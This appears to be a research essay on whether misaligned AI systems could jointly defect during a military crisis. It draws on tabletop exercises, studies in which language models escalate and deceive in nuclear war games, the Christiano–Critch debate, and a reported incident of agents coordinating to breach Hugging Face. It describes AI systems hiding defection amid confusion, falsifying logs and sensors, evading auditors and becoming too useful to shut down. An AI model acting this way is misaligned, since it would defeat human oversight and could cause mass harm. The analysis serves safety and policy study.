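People who fear a cyberattack may also cut network connections. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes exercises at the think tank RAND in which participants faced a huge cyberattack from an unknown source. The participants thought it sensible to isolate suspect data centres, whoever was responsible. Isolation would make a cascade of defections harder, since a system that can't see others defect has no reason to follow them.

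Cutting communication links during a crisis could also cut off the people who monitor AI systems. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said at a conference covered by Harper that the military needs computing power in containers close to the fighting. A misaligned system on one of those computers might lose contact with other systems that could defect with it, but supervisors elsewhere would also lose contact with it. Cutting the links therefore makes joint defection harder, but may make it easier for a single system to defect unnoticed.

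The pressure to act quickly is harder to counter. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) warns that AI may shorten the time available to respond to a threat and make failures harder to address. If a tool gives a commander new targets within seconds, an officer who spends an hour checking them loses most of the tool's advantage. Another RAND report, *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), describes an exercise about a race with China to build artificial general intelligence. Participants favoured more aggressive responses if they thought the first country to succeed would gain an advantage, and those responses would have required the US government to bypass its usual procedures.

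Leaders can also take decisions back from machines when the stakes are highest. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy's advisers talked for 43 hours in recorded meetings alone (Payne 2026, *AI Arms and Influence*). But a committee can give only a few decisions that much attention. It could not discuss 340 targets a day, let alone every fuel delivery. In a crisis, fewer people would probably make the gravest decisions, and machines would probably make more of the small ones. The small ones might be more useful to a misaligned system that wanted to gain influence unnoticed, because nobody would have time to review them.

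### Systems too useful to switch off

The Pentagon's AI chief says Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the US military used to analyse data (Croxton, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, 2026). A commander who came to distrust Maven would therefore have fewer other systems to turn to than before. In March 2026, the deputy defense secretary ordered officials to make Maven a program of record, which would give it a formal place in the defence budget.

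Dependence is the most worrying of these mechanisms because it could change both numbers that mattered in the coup model. If few people can still do the work by hand, a smaller group of defecting systems is enough to defeat them. If operators can't manage without a system during a war, they can't credibly threaten to shut it down, so it has less to lose from a failed attempt.

Participants in the RAND exercises thought the US government would be bad at shutting down machines that AI might have taken over. They did not know which vehicles, robots and control systems were most vulnerable, and expected to need help from the manufacturers, some of them foreign. Some thought shutdown switches would have to be physical, since a compromised machine might not respond to a software command. In two of the exercises, participants also worried about how putting such switches in so many products would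 affect security and civil rights.

Politics could cause further delay. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In the scenario, criminals were using an AI model for cyberattacks, and the state had publicly backed and funded the model's developer. Acting against the company meant admitting a failure and damaging a national asset. The officials also could not independently assess the model, so they had to rely on the company's account of the risks. No AI system had escaped control in this scenario, but a government that suspected a state-backed company's model of disloyalty would face the same problems.

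A government can reduce its dependence on AI systems before a crisis by keeping manual controls and people who know how to use them. The RAND participants wanted backups for essential services such as finance, food and health care. Backups would also make it easier to act on a suspicion that a system has defected, because an official could switch it off for a day without losing the war.

### War games with AI models in charge

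AI systems could also make crises more frequent or severe by giving aggressive advice. In a 2024 study, Rivera and colleagues had language models run imaginary countries. Most of the models escalated, some started arms races, and a few games ended in nuclear use. The models also escalated suddenly, in no reliable pattern. Lamparth and colleagues found, also in 2024, that models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

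Payne used newer models and longer games in a February 2026 study. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises, which lasted 329 turns in total. Each model played each of the others six times and itself once. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced their intended action and then secretly chose one, which could differ from the announcement. The available actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

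In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic strike or went further. The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used tactical nuclear weapons or went further | 86% | 64% | 79% |
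| Threatened a strategic strike or went further | 64% | 36% | 29% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 14% | 7% |
| Wins against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins against other models, with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

The models also deceived each other. Gemini did what it had announced only half the time, while Claude and GPT-5.2 did so on about three-quarters of their turns. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but 60 to 70% of its more serious moves went further than it had announced.

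Payne had told these models to play national leaders. When Claude deceived the other side, it did so for the country it was leading. The results are therefore evidence about how AI might escalate a conflict, but they are not evidence that it would turn against the people it works for.

GPT-5.2 played very differently when games had a deadline. Without one, it rarely used nuclear weapons and lost every game against the other models, but with one, it used them in every game and won most of the time. In one game, it showed restraint for 18 turns and then launched a large nuclear campaign on the 19th, just before time ran out. It did not choose all-out war, but a simulated accident escalated its attack to that level. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effects of the two. Still, a military that had tested GPT-5.2 only without deadlines would have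 thought it cautious, which is a good reason to test AI systems under the kind of pressure a crisis would bring.

The rules probably account for some of the aggression. On each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory, and enough territory won the game. The differences between the models are uncertain because there were only 21 games.

Jensen and colleagues found that models chose nuclear options much less often in August 2026, when they asked eight models to choose from a list of options in 76 escalation scenarios. The models threatened or used nuclear weapons in 8 to 23% of their answers. For three of the models, the rate rose when the researchers added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and mentioning a nuclear strike as a possible response.

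The models were also inconsistent. When Jensen and colleagues asked a model the same question five times, shuffling the order of the options, all five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. Copies of one model might therefore react to a crisis less uniformly than the common-cause argument implies. But the questions were about what a country should do, so the experiment doesn't show whether copies would agree more or less about whether to defect.

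### When defection looks like an enemy attack

A government that finds its fuel missing and its monitoring systems silent during a blockade will probably suspect the other side first. RAND ran exercises on this problem in four two-hour sessions, starting in spring 2025. The 50 participants, 17 of them current or former US officials and the rest analysts, played the president's senior national security advisers.

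In the first half of each session, a cyberattack took over vehicles, drones, robots and control systems for water and power. It killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and intelligence reports described similar attacks around the world, but nobody knew who was behind them. In the second half, set a week later, participants learned that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading across the world's computers and taking over factories, and their goals were unknown.

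Participants' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to head off Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks before the AI spread. They saw that doing both would be difficult because mobilizing forces near Taiwan would make it very hard to ask Beijing for close cooperation.

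International tension makes even careful investigators more likely to blame an enemy for an attack by a rogue AI. Suppose they find traces that are five times as likely if a rogue AI attacked as if an enemy did. If they had thought the two causes equally likely, they should now be 83% sure that AI was responsible. But if tension had made an enemy attack ten times as likely as one by a rogue AI, the same traces should leave them only 33% sure. The numbers are invented, but investigators would need much stronger evidence in a crisis to correctly identify a rogue AI as the attacker.

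In the exercise, it took a week to reach the right answer. OpenAI took nine days to discover that its own agents had stolen data from Hugging Face, although it had access to their records and no enemy to suspect. A government might have neither advantage, especially if its AI systems had falsified their logs.

A similar problem arose in 86% of Payne's games, where at least one accident made a move more aggressive than the model had intended and the other side could not tell it was an accident. One model planned to use its own accident as cover for a deliberate nuclear threat. A misaligned AI system could benefit, even without planning to, if its actions were mistaken for an enemy's, since retaliation would keep both governments busy and make them less willing to share information.

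The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes another exercise built around this uncertainty. Participants received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI company, then saw signs of foreign interference. Loss of control and foreign interference could also occur together, because a foreign government might steal a misaligned model or help it escape, as Chinese hackers do in AI Futures Project's scenario.

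### Would rival states warn each other?

Once participants in the RAND exercises knew that AI was responsible, all four groups considered international cooperation, including with China, vital. They wanted a back channel to Beijing that officials had set up and become familiar with beforehand. They also feared that other states would take advantage of the emergency, and asked for ways to deter them. The exercises support the idea that a common threat could unite enemies, but only after both sides accept that the threat is real. They show only what Americans said they would want, since no Chinese officials had to decide whether to believe them.

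Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Analysts in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) considered AI a shared risk for the two countries but expected competition to hinder cooperation. The channel could save days in an emergency, but a government would still have to decide whether to use it, and by warning an enemy that its AI systems had stopped obeying orders, it would reveal where it was weak.

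*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to argue that shared dangers such as misalignment could create conditions for rivals to cooperate. To cooperate during a war, each side would have to believe that AI was more dangerous than its enemy. Shutting systems down together would be harder than sharing a warning, because the side that shut down first would be fighting without its AI until the other followed.

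Governments have been reluctant to limit themselves even in calmer times. At a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed 20 principles, which included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons. The United States and China did not sign. According to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible restrictions but fear falling behind their adversaries. In the European exercises, negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis, and officials debated whether they were in a crisis at all. They wanted governments to agree in advance on the thresholds for one.

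Separation between rival states also limits what their AI systems could do together. Mazol said that the Pentagon can't train models on classified data in commercial data centres and wants data centres of its own. Systems on opposite sides of a war might therefore have no way to communicate. Their assignments would also conflict. An air defence system is meant to stop the other side's missiles, so it would gain nothing by helping the system that aims them. It might even detect that the enemy's systems had stopped obeying orders.

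Misaligned systems in two countries wouldn't need to communicate to defect in the same week, since a war between those countries could prompt them both. A government that noticed trouble in its enemy's supply network would have good reason to keep quiet and press its advantage. It would have a strong reason to send a warning only when it began to suspect its own systems, and by then they might have been acting against it for days.

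## Would aligning each AI system be enough?

If every AI system pursued what its users intended, joint defection could not happen, because no system would have a reason to defect. People might still lose control in some other way. In 2021, Christiano and Critch argued about this in the comments under Critch's post about the Production Web, a hypothetical network of automated companies that eventually uses up the farmland and oxygen people need.

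Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, started the dispute by commenting that the machines in these stories fail in the ordinary way, since they don't serve their own users and owners. Critch asked for a single decision by one system that showed this. Christiano replied that an aligned company would automate, trade and produce as fast as its competitors, and asked at what point it would use its resources against its shareholders. He also asked why its automated chief executive wouldn't explain to the board where things were heading. The companies in the story still manage to build factories and supply electricity, he argued, so if oxygen were running out, an aligned system should put the same effort into securing oxygen.

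Critch answered that the board would have given up those conversations. At first the automated executive meets the directors regularly, and they correct it. The meetings slow the company down, so the directors tell it to act without them. Even if it warns them that its decisions will match their wishes less closely, they tell it to "do it anyway; done is better than perfect". Every board wishes the other boards would stop, but they fail to reach an agreement, and Critch pointed to antitrust law as one obstacle.

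Christiano considered this executive plainly misaligned. He saw a system that keeps its owners happy from day to day while drifting away from what they really want as a central example of what alignment research tries to prevent. The disagreement was partly about the meaning of "aligned", since Critch treated alignment as a matter of degree, and the executive starts out with a lot of it. Another commenter suggested that the two might be imagining different check-ins. The system was only slightly misaligned to begin with if a small team could correct it in a couple of days, but badly misaligned if each check-in took a large part of the effort that went into training it.

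Critch also warned against rounding "almost aligned" up to "aligned", because 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. If a million systems each had a 99.99% chance of being aligned, about 100 would probably be misaligned. Joint defection, however, requires enough misaligned systems, and 100 in a million would be too few unless they held unusually powerful positions.

### How strong the pressure would have to be

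Christiano agreed that competition makes companies produce and save a great deal, but thought that looking after people would cost them very little. He imagined an economy where the average investor saves 99% of income and one investor saves only 95%. He estimated that the second investor's share of wealth would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction of income saved, the fall is closer to a third, which strengthens his point. He added that taxes usually move far more than this from high savers to low savers.

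Critch thought small advantages would add up. Suppose two rival cultures both want to preserve human values, but a faction in one of them cares more about efficiency. The change is too subtle for the two sides' leaders to meet and regulate it. The faction's companies make its country more productive, and by the time the other country feels threatened, the first country's leaders can no longer restrain the faction. The second country then lets a similar faction grow. Critch thought the two factions might cooperate better than the countries around them because they shared one simple goal.

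Christiano asked for an example. He argued that if American and Chinese companies both made widgets, an American company that gave its methods to Chinese ones would do worse than one that sold them, so competition would drive out the generous company. Critch replied that two monopolies could agree to charge each other less if both gained, but any companies can make a deal like that, whatever their goals. His reply does not explain why the AI systems of rival countries would cooperate more easily than the countries themselves. Stories where misaligned systems bargain their way to a joint defection have the same weak point.

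Shulman, who joined the discussion, doubted that governments would do nothing. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China produced roughly two-fifths of the world's output and had an even larger share of the AI industry. They have regulated companies and invaded small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction. If their AI advisers were aligned well enough not to lie about approaching extinction, the leaders would learn that they were going to die too. Shulman thought that these states were few enough to reach an agreement and rich enough to spend heavily on safety while staying ahead of everyone else. This could change if AI let small countries or companies match the great powers.

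### Whether a revolt across companies counts as one takeover

In an exchange with Shulman, Critch estimated at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their technology this century until humanity went extinct against its will. Critch put the chance of a "unipolar" takeover of the world at about 3% at most. Both estimates were well below what Critch would have given three years earlier, because computer scientists had begun to discuss such dangers and governments were pressing to regulate the industry.

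Shulman expected that aligning each AI system reasonably well with its user would remove most of the risk of a robot rebellion, whether it involved one developer's software or software from several companies or countries. He thought both kinds of rebellion were substantial possibilities and asked, in effect, how to classify the second kind. A rebellion across many companies could start with one of them. A developer that skimped on alignment might outcompete the rest, or a flaw in a leading company's software might spread to everyone who used it. We could then infer little about the cause from the number of companies involved.

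We can't derive a probability of joint defection from Critch's two figures. A revolt by systems from several countries isn't unipolar, so the 3% doesn't include it. It might be the last step of the process in the 10% scenario, but only if people had gradually given up control beforehand and the revolt killed everyone. Neither figure would cover a revolt that left people alive and powerless.

Later that year, on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano guessed that failure to align AI made the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation. This is an average over all outcomes, including those where alignment succeeds. If people failed at alignment as badly as possible, Christiano thought the loss would be close to total. Christiano was estimating lost potential and Critch the chance of particular events, so the similar size of their figures doesn't mean they agreed.

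### A story in which every machine is misaligned

Christiano published *Another (outer) alignment failure story* in April 2021, prompted by Critch's post. In the story, AI systems design factories, invest money and plan for wars that people can no longer follow, so people judge the systems by results. At first the systems cheat crudely. A financial adviser puts a client into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city as long as the messages leaving it make everything look fine.

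People penalize whatever problems they later discover and add more cameras and auditors. The systems learn to avoid anything that would eventually cause a report of trouble. Some AI watchdogs always find something frightening and others always reassure, depending on how people trained them, so their warnings become useless. Eventually, machines take over the sensors and data centres and make the records show good news forever. They stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

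The machines in this story can defect together without a war. They don't need a leader or a bargain either, because each machine's goal is to make its own record look good, and those goals are compatible. Christiano wrote that every machine in the story is misaligned; none is trying to help people and failing because of how the others behave. He considered the story pessimistic about how hard alignment would be and optimistic about how well society would respond. He also thought training was somewhat unlikely to produce exactly these goals, and expected machines with other misaligned goals to turn against people sooner.

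Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, found Christiano's and Critch's stories very similar. Critch's presents the disaster as a failure to coordinate and Christiano's as a failure to align AI, but Shah thought each story needed both failures and would stop being plausible if people largely fixed either one. Critch agreed. In Christiano's story, people are able to shut the machines down for a long time, but a country that did so alone would accept "military irrelevance". Its own AI systems could show it forecasts of what would happen if China carried on.

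### Two questions inside one dispute

Christiano and Critch argued about whether aligned systems would still produce a catastrophe and whether competition is the reason people would deploy misaligned ones. They were much closer on competition. Shulman, who mostly sided with Christiano, wrote that competitive pressure was the main reason anyone would give badly aligned systems enough freedom to cause a catastrophe. The remaining disagreement was largely about where a new researcher would do the most good. Critch expected companies to work hard on alignment anyway and wanted more people to study bargaining between companies and states, while Christiano thought it was easier to make progress on alignment.

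Christiano has the better case on whether the Production Web shows that aligned systems could be unsafe. To destroy the oxygen supply, its companies would have to keep going long after their owners would want them to stop, so it is hard to call them aligned. Aligned systems can still cause harm, though. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that a system can match its specification perfectly and still make things worse once other systems react to it. They imagine three AI booking services that make phantom restaurant reservations to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' systems overbook in response, and hundreds of people go without dinner while tables in fully booked restaurants stand empty. This kind of failure is real, but people would notice it the same evening and could fix it.

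A war might leave no time for that. One commenter described a version of Critch's Flash War in which the AI systems try to serve their governments but are bad at military bargaining. The systems recommend automatic threats and persuade their leaders, in good faith, that the threats are safe. Something triggers the threats, and the fighting moves too fast for anyone to stop it. Shulman found it implausible that leaders would give such incompetent systems so much control, since an AI powerful enough for the job should be able to forecast the danger. The commenter answered that leaders might trust a system with war because it had done well at other things, and that governments have trusted overconfident military bureaucracies before.

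Shulman's objection is about competence, so even if it is right, alignment alone would not prevent a Flash War. He also accepted that the United States and China might wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks even with aligned AI advisers, although he thought they probably wouldn't. Joint defection, by contrast, always requires misaligned systems.

### What each remedy would interrupt

Intervening at any of the steps that lead to joint defection could stop it. The table also shows whether each remedy would help against a Flash War, where the systems may all be loyal.

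| Remedy | What it would interrupt | Help against a Flash War |
|---|---|---|
| Better alignment | Many systems being misaligned | Little, unless the systems also forecast well |
| Different models | One flaw affecting many systems | Some, if a second detector can expose a false alarm |
| Human-run fallbacks | AI systems holding too much power to replace | Little |
| Limits on delegation | A crisis giving systems more freedom | Yes, if people have independent information |
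| Shared warnings | A government mistaking defection for an enemy attack | Yes |
| Distrust between agents | One defection leading to others | Little |
| Terms that reward cooperation | Defection paying better than obedience | None |

Better alignment is the most direct remedy, and it need not be perfect. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* argues that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence and that detection matters more than prevention. Critch raised the best objection, that developers release a system once it is reliable enough for their purposes, so better methods would bring the release date forward without making the released system safer. But if developers weigh reliability against speed, better methods would also make the released systems better aligned. Christiano pointed out that the companies in the Production Web make this tradeoff when they adopt less reliably aligned technology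 because it can do more. Critch replied that "reliable enough" would mean enough to give each owner an advantage, which could fall well short of what humanity needs.

Using different models for different jobs would reduce the chance that one flaw makes most systems defect at once. But each additional model is another that an attacker could corrupt or that could go wrong in training. Suppose each supplier has a 5% chance per year of someone secretly corrupting its model. With six independent suppliers instead of one, the yearly chance that at least one model is corrupted rises from 5% to about 26%, though each model would run only a sixth of the systems. Using six suppliers is therefore safer if a defection needs half the systems, but riskier if one supplier's model could do the damage alone. Requiring different models makes most sense where one AI system checks another, so that both have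 to fail before a fault gets through.

Keeping people who can run essential services by hand raises the share of AI systems that would have to defect. But people lose skills they don't use. Trivedi and colleagues describe radiologists who become worse at reading scans without AI and catch fewer of the errors the AI misses, while trainees learn to see what the AI marks. A fallback could therefore remain in official plans for years after it had stopped working. Regular practice would prevent this but slow work down, and a state that feared its rival might be unwilling to accept that. Practicing in a few essential services, such as fuel for hospitals, would cause much less disruption than practicing across a whole economy, so governments should start there.

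Limits on delegation would stop officials from handing more decisions to AI when they have the least time to supervise it, but that is also when the limits are hardest to keep. The commenter who described the Flash War with loyal systems pointed out that once fighting had started, leaders might not want to override their AI for fear of being at a disadvantage. Human approval did not help in one version of the Flash War, and slowing everything down isn't enough either. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* includes a slow war in which both sides reluctantly keep building more lethal robots, and the casualties gradually wear the population down. The most useful limits would cover irreversible actions and require evidence from a source the AI system doesn't control.

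An agreement to share warnings could keep two governments from blaming each other for what their AI systems had done, but only if the warning first reached someone with the authority to send it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments and failed to act on them. One team had seen agents using a message board in late May, but according to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the security incident of 5 July did not know that the board existed. If a warning can get lost inside one company, it can also get lost between a supply depot and a foreign ministry. States could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance that certain events must be reported even if no one understands them, such as an AI system giving itself administrator rights on a military network.

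*OpenAI Agents Coordinated via Makeshift Message Board Ahead of Hugging Face Hack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that after the July attack, OpenAI announced new training environments meant to stop misbehavior from spreading between agents. They will teach models to distrust instructions that other agents send outside approved channels. OpenAI describes one agent that recognized it should not harm real infrastructure and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" and gave it six minutes. The training might well have helped the first agent refuse. But in the outside investigators' sample, most of the agents seem to have joined the attack without an order, and an agent that distrusts its peers' orders can still copy a method that works. Agents that ignored one another might also ignore an honest agent's warning, so the training would have to teach them to pass warnings on to people.

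Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, argue for giving advanced AI systems some basic legal rights, such as the rights to own property and make contracts, so that even a misaligned system would have something to gain from peace. In the worked model of a crisis, rewarding loyal systems kept them obedient by lowering the cut-off for defecting to 0.14, below the required share of 0.20.

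However, a system could spend its earnings on influence. If it bought enough servers and allies to lower the required share to 0.12, defection would again be the better choice, and people would have financed the defection. Carlier and Davidson also raised this danger. Governments could forbid AI systems to buy servers or weapons, but a misaligned system that wanted servers would have less reason to accept the deal.
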